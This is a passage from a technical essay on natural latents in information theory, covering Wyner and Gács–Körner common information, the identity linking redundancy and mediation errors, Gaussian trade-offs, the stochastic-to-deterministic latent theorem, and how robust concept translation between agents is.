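If an exact natural latent exists, then C_GK = I(X;Y) = C_W. To see this, let Λ be one. Since X determines Λ, the information that Λ carries about the observables is its full entropy, I(X,Y;Λ) = H(Λ). Λ is a variable that Alice and Bob could both compute in the Gács–Körner problem, so H(Λ) ≤ C_GK. It is also a mediator, so C_W ≤ I(X,Y;Λ). Together these give

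C_W ≤ H(Λ) ≤ C_GK.

But C_GK ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W for every pair of variables, so all of these quantities are equal, and Λ attains Wyner's minimum. Λ is also the common part J, up to a relabelling of its values, because as a redund it is a function of J and as a mediator it determines J.

Conversely, suppose that C_GK = I(X;Y). Then the decomposition I(X;Y) = H(J) + I(X;Y|J) gives I(X;Y|J) = 0, so J is a mediator as well as a redund, and therefore a natural latent. This agrees with Wentworth and Lorell's description, in which an exact natural latent exists when X and Y are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. Such a constraint is an equation f(X) = g(Y) that holds with certainty.

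For variables with finitely many values, the equality C_W = I(X;Y) is also sufficient for a deterministic natural latent to exist. A mediator Λ that carries only I(X;Y) bits must have I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;X|Y) = 0, because otherwise the earlier proof that I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y) would give a strict inequality. Λ is therefore an exact natural latent in the stochastic sense. Wentworth and Lorell observe that the distribution of Λ given X must then equal its distribution given Y, with probability 1. This distribution is itself a variable, and X and Y each determine it. Given the distribution, the value of Λ provides no further information about X and Y. Since X and Y are independent given both the distribution and Λ, they are also independent given the distribution alone. The distribution is therefore a deterministic natural latent.

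In the examples with X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), the three measures agree and A is a natural latent when A, B and C are independent. When C is a noisy copy of B, the measures differ, so no exact natural latent exists, although A is still a redund.

### A minimum without a guarantee

For variables with finitely many values, Wyner's problem always has a solution. A natural latent must be minimal in a stronger sense, because every other mediator has to determine it. Such a variable may not exist, just as the set {4, 6} has a smallest member but no member that divides the other.

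The noisy bit pair at p = 0.1 shows the difference. Suppose Alice uses Wyner's optimal latent, which carries 0.873 bits about the observables, and Bob uses X, which carries 1 bit. Bob's latent is more informative, but he cannot recover Alice's from it. His best guess, Λ_A = X, is wrong 5.3% of the time, and H(Λ_A|X) = h(0.0528) = 0.298 bits.

It would not help if Bob also used a latent of Wyner's optimal kind. X and Y do not fully determine either latent, and the remaining randomness in Alice's may be independent of that in Bob's. In that case the two latents almost always match when X = Y, but match only half the time when X and Y differ. Overall they disagree in 5.6% of cases, and H(Λ_A|Λ_B) is 0.310 bits. Wyner's measure does not reflect this disagreement because it counts only the information that a latent carries about the observables, but an agent translating concepts needs the value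 of the latent itself.

Alice cannot fix this by choosing a different latent. A latent that is a function of every mediator must be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, and for noisy bits only a constant qualifies, which explains none of the dependence between X and Y. Wyner's latent still gives her a weak guarantee. For any exact mediator Bob might use, the theorem limits H(Λ_A|Λ_B) to 0.298 + 0.298 = 0.596 bits, out of the 1 bit of entropy in Λ_A.

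### More than two observables

With many observables, a natural latent must make all of them independent, and each one alone must determine it. A single roll of a die gives little information about the die's bias, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500 and treating each batch as one observable. Grouping does not always help. In the earlier example of three independent fair bits S, T and U, with X = (S, T), Y = (T, U) and Z = (U, S), each pair of observables has an exact natural latent, such as T for X and Y, but the three together have none.

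Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such cases by allowing a separate latent for each group of observables, here T, U and S for the three pairs. A group's score is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of its members, with each latent's entropy conditioned on the latents for larger groups containing its own. The score is never below the group's joint entropy, and a condensation is perfect when every score equals that entropy. If Λ is the shared latent for X and Y, and X and Y themselves are the private latents, the pair's score exceeds its minimum by I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X,Y), and the scores for X and Y alone exceed theirs by H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). The condensation is therefore perfect exactly when Λ is a natural latent. In any near-perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two observables together form an approximate mediator, but recovering it may take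 all the observables except one. For example, any two of X, Y and Z determine (S, T, U), but no single one does. Eisenstat's theorem that two perfect condensations must largely agree includes, as a special case, the result that two exact natural latents determine each other. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives an example of approximate condensations built from sums of rolls of biased dice and asks for less artificial examples.

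## How close a latent can come to meeting both conditions

Unless p is 0, ½ or 1, the noisy bit pair has no exact natural latent, so any latent for it must have some mediation error or some redundancy error. An identity links the two kinds of error. For every latent,

I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. To derive the identity, expand I(X,Λ;Y) in both possible orders, which gives

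I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

The chain rule also gives I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Λ;Y). Adding the two equations cancels I(Λ;Y).

If the latent mediates perfectly, the smallest possible sum of the two redundancy errors is C_W − I(X;Y). For the noisy bit pair at p = 0.1, this is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. Wyner's optimal latent reaches this minimum with two equal redundancy errors of 0.171 bits. Its deterministic error is 0.298 bits, which is the 0.171 bits plus the 0.127 bits of randomness left in the latent when both observables are known. Using X as the latent makes one redundancy error zero but the other h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, which gives a larger total.

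At the other extreme, when both redundancy errors are zero, the latent can carry at most C_GK bits about the observables. By the identity, the mediation error is then at least I(X;Y) − C_GK. For noisy bits C_GK is zero, so this bound is the full mutual information, 0.531 bits.

### Assisted common information

The identity predates natural latents and was first applied to them in 2026. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran derived it in *Assisted Common Information* (2011), while studying an extension of the Gács–Körner problem that they had introduced the year before. As in the original problem, Alice sees many draws of X and Bob sees the matching draws of Y. In the extension, a helper who sees both sequences sends each of them a separate message, and they must then agree on a variable with high probability. X and Y may still be dependent given that variable.

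Three numbers describe the outcome: the rate of the message to Alice, the rate of the message to Bob, and the remaining dependence per draw. Up to an arbitrarily small margin, a combination is achievable exactly when some latent Λ has I(Λ;Y|X), I(Λ;X|Y) and I(X;Y|Λ) no larger than the respective numbers. These three quantities are the errors of a stochastic natural latent, so a redundancy error is the rate at which an observer needs help to obtain the latent.

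For noisy bits at p = 0.1, the helper must send at least 0.342 bits per draw in total for the agreed variable to explain all the dependence. If only Bob receives help, the minimum rises to 0.469 bits, because the agreed variable must then determine X. In Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's formula for Wyner's measure, C_W equals I(X;Y) plus the least total help that leaves no dependence unexplained. This formula is the identity at zero mediation error.

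In the Gray–Wyner network, each redundancy error is also the amount by which a decoder's incoming data exceeds the minimum it needs. In the noisy bit example, each decoder receives 0.873 shared bits and 0.298 private bits per draw, for a total of 1.171, to reproduce a sequence with an entropy of 1 bit per draw. The excess is again 0.171 bits.

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran wanted these quantities for cryptography. In an oblivious transfer, the receiver obtains one of the sender's two strings without revealing which one. Suppose Alice and Bob hold the results of two such transfers, one in each direction. A latent made up of both choices and both received strings explains all the dependence between them. Each party lacks only the other's one-bit choice, so the total redundancy error is 2 bits, however long the strings are. The least possible total for a pair of single-bit transfers is also 2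 bits, and no secure protocol can increase the least possible total. A pair of long-string transfers therefore yields at most one pair of single-bit transfers. The best earlier bound grew with the length of the strings.

### The Gaussian trade-off

Accepting a little mediation error may reduce the redundancy errors. The relaxed Wyner problem is to find the smallest I(X,Y;Λ) when the mediation error may be as large as γ. Because I(X;Y) is fixed, the identity implies that the latent that solves this problem also minimizes the total redundancy error under the same limit.

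Sula and Gastpar solved the relaxed problem for Gaussian variables. Let X and Y have correlation ρ, and let r be the correlation that remains between them given Λ, so that γ = −½ log(1 − r²). The smallest I(X,Y;Λ) is then

½ log[(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))].

Subtracting I(X;Y) = −½ log(1 − ρ²) and adding γ gives a total redundancy error of log[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]. The larger of the two errors is therefore at least

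½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

One latent attains this value on both sides. It has the same form as Wyner's optimal Gaussian latent, X = σΛ + √(1−σ²) N₁ and Y = σΛ + √(1−σ²) N₂, except that the noises N₁ and N₂ have correlation r, and σ² = (ρ − r)/(1 − r). Setting r = 0 gives Wyner's latent, and setting r = ρ gives σ = 0, so X and Y don't depend on Λ. The hard part of Sula and Gastpar's proof was showing that no non-Gaussian latent does better.

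The first small relaxation of the mediation condition reduces the redundancy error the most. At ρ = 0.9, perfect mediation requires a redundancy error of 0.463 bits per side. Allowing r = 0.3 leaves 0.068 bits of dependence unexplained, about 6% of the mutual information, and reduces the redundancy error by 41%, to 0.274 bits.

If all three errors matter equally, the best latent makes them equal. Setting −½ log(1 − r²) equal to the redundancy error gives r = ρ/(1 + ρ). As ρ approaches 1, r approaches ½ and each error approaches −½ log(¾), or about 0.21 bits.

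| ρ | I(X;Y) | Redundancy error per side with perfect mediation | Each error when all three are equal | Equal error as a share of I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.183 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 7% |
| 0.9999 | 6.144 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 3% |

The errors in the first row are small only because the two variables have very little mutual information. Whenever ρ is below 0.618, perfect mediation requires a redundancy error on each side that is larger than the variables' mutual information.

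Real observations usually have many components. A change of coordinates turns any two Gaussian vectors into independent pairs of scalars, each with its own correlation, and Sula and Gastpar worked out how to divide the permitted mediation error among them. Conditioning on the best latent reduces every correlation above a threshold r to r, and the latent ignores the other pairs. Suppose two pairs have correlations 0.9 and 0.3, and the permitted mediation error is 0.136 bits. Then r is 0.3, and the latent describes only the first pair. If it also explained the second pair completely, the mediation error would fall by 0.068 bits, but each redundancy error would rise by 0.189 bits.

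### What half a bit means

With perfect mediation, the redundancy error of a Gaussian pair is ½ log(1 + ρ) on each side. The error rises towards half a bit as the two views become more alike, so a shared concept seems hardest to find when the views are nearly identical. At ρ = 1 the error drops to zero, because X and Y are identical and X itself can serve as the latent.

The variance of the latent explains this odd result. Wyner's latent has variance 1 − ρ given X alone and (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) given both X and Y. Learning Y after X therefore divides the variance by 1 + ρ, which lowers the entropy of the Gaussian latent by ½ log(1 + ρ). The factor 1 + ρ approaches 2 as ρ approaches 1, just as averaging two equally good measurements halves the variance no matter how precise they are.

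In the two-microphone example, where ρ = 0.99, one recording determines the speaker's voice to within a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the voice has a standard deviation of 1. Both recordings together determine it to within 0.071. At ρ = 0.9999, these figures shrink to 0.01 and 0.0071. The redundancy error is still half a bit, but as ρ approaches 1 it concerns finer detail and becomes a smaller fraction of the information the recordings share.

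The sudden drop at ρ = 1 also depends on the unlimited precision of continuous variables. For noisy bits, the redundancy error of Wyner's latent falls from 0.171 bits per side at p = 0.1 to 0.114 at p = 0.05 and 0.020 at p = 0.005, and tends smoothly to zero as p does. The error also tends to zero for views that take values in any fixed, finite set, because C_W and the mutual information both change continuously and both equal H(X) when the views coincide.

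A coin of unknown bias behaves like the Gaussian pair because its bias is continuous. In Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the redundancy error of the bias is 0.50 bits, because the second batch doubles the sample. With a million flips in each batch, the shared information rises from 3.9 to about 8.9 bits, but the error does not change. The median of the first batch has much smaller redundancy errors, but it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the 1,000-flip batches share.

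It does not follow directly that a person's concept and an AI system's version of it must always differ by such a remainder. The redundancy error measures how much a second view adds to what one view reveals about a single latent, so it applies to observers who each have one view. Wentworth and Lorell's agents both model X and Y, and they could use exactly the same latent. A conclusion about two agents' concepts requires either assuming that each agent forms its concept from one view alone or bounding H(Λ_A|Λ_B), the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent given Bob's. The translation theorem provides such a bound, but it uses the deterministic errors, which are infinite for a continuous latent like the voice.

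### From stochastic to deterministic latents

If Alice's latent Λ is X rounded to a grid, the deterministic errors are finite. X determines Λ exactly, and Y leaves it uncertain mainly when X is near a boundary between cells. If ρ is close to 1 and each cell is about four times as wide as √(1 − ρ²), the standard deviation of X given Y, then H(Λ|Y) and the mediation error are both about 0.63 bits. By the translation theorem, any exact mediator that Bob uses determines Λ to within about 0.63 bits, even if X and Y share hundreds of bits.

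The largest error of the rounded latent is about three times the 0.21-bit minimum for stochastic latents. At lower correlations Alice can use a constant, whose only error equals the mutual information. At ρ = 0.9 that error is 1.198 bits, 6.5 times the stochastic minimum at that correlation. So for every Gaussian pair, one of these two latents has a largest error within some fixed multiple of the stochastic minimum.

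In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a general proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of roughly ε, such as 2ε or 3ε. The question matters because the deterministic form gives the stronger translation guarantee, while the stochastic form is easier to find in data. The stochastic form is easier to find because one can search a dataset for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

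That August they published a proof with a factor of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof transformed a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in several steps, each of which was supposed to multiply the error by only a small factor. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through it for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the factor, and found a fatal flaw in one step. Nobody repaired the argument.

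A different proof settled the question in August 2026. Language models helped write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any variables X and Y with finitely many values, some function of X and Y has a total deterministic error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. Each total is the mediation error plus both redundancy errors. C does not depend on the number of values. The first proof had C = 1,771, and later ones reduced it to 698 and then 96. Another proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

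So approximate stochastic natural latents imply approximate deterministic ones, but the guarantee is too loose for many uses. With C = 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 0.96 bits. For the noisy bit pair at p = 0.1, even a constant latent does better, with a total of 0.531 bits. The smallest valid C is probably much less than 96, although it cannot be below 1.948. For the same noisy bit pair, the best function of the two bits is X itself, with a total error of 0.469 bits, which is 1.37 times the 0.342 bits of Wyner's latent.

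The theorem bounds the total error because a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent may not have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one, is false. For the same noisy bits, take a latent that reveals X with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. It explains 1% of the dependence, and its total redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant explains none of the dependence, so its mediation error is slightly larger and the stricter version rules it out. Any other function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. Lowering the 1% further can make this ratio arbitrarily large. Under the total-error version, the constant is a good replacement, because its total error is 0.531 bits and the stochastic latent's is 0.530.

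### Agents who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. In the June 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth asks what happens when their probabilities are only approximately the same.

Suppose X and Y are each a million bits long. Alice is certain that they are the same random string. Bob thinks they are the same with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise independent. The relative entropy of Alice's distribution from Bob's is only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million, and Bob would adopt Alice's distribution if he learned that the strings match. But for Alice, the whole string is an exact natural latent. For Bob, the mutual information between X and Y is about a billionth of a bit, so a constant is a nearly perfect natural latent, and that constant gives no information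 about Alice's latent.

This may not be a flaw in the definition, since short but decisive evidence can reasonably change which concepts suit a system, as when one experiment decides between two theories of the brain. The two distributions are also close only when relative entropy is measured in one direction. In the other direction it is infinite, because Alice rules out every unequal pair, and the two distributions assign almost opposite probabilities to X equaling Y. Even so, the example shows that a difference of a few dozen bits between two agents' models can make the translation guarantee useless.

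*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* partly remedies this with a follow-up theorem, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem concerns a weighted mixture of several distributions and a latent whose value is assigned by one fixed rule given the observables. If the latent stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture.

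Bob's constant fails this test because, if he raises the probability of a match from 2⁻⁵⁰ to one half, it leaves about half a million bits of dependence between X and Y unexplained. A better latent equals the string when X and Y match and is blank when they differ. Its mediation error is negligible at any weight, and each redundancy error is at most 1 bit, the uncertainty about whether the strings match. Under Alice's distribution it equals her own latent, so Bob could use it to communicate with her. But the constant looks just as good under Bob's own probabilities, so he has to know which other distributions to test.
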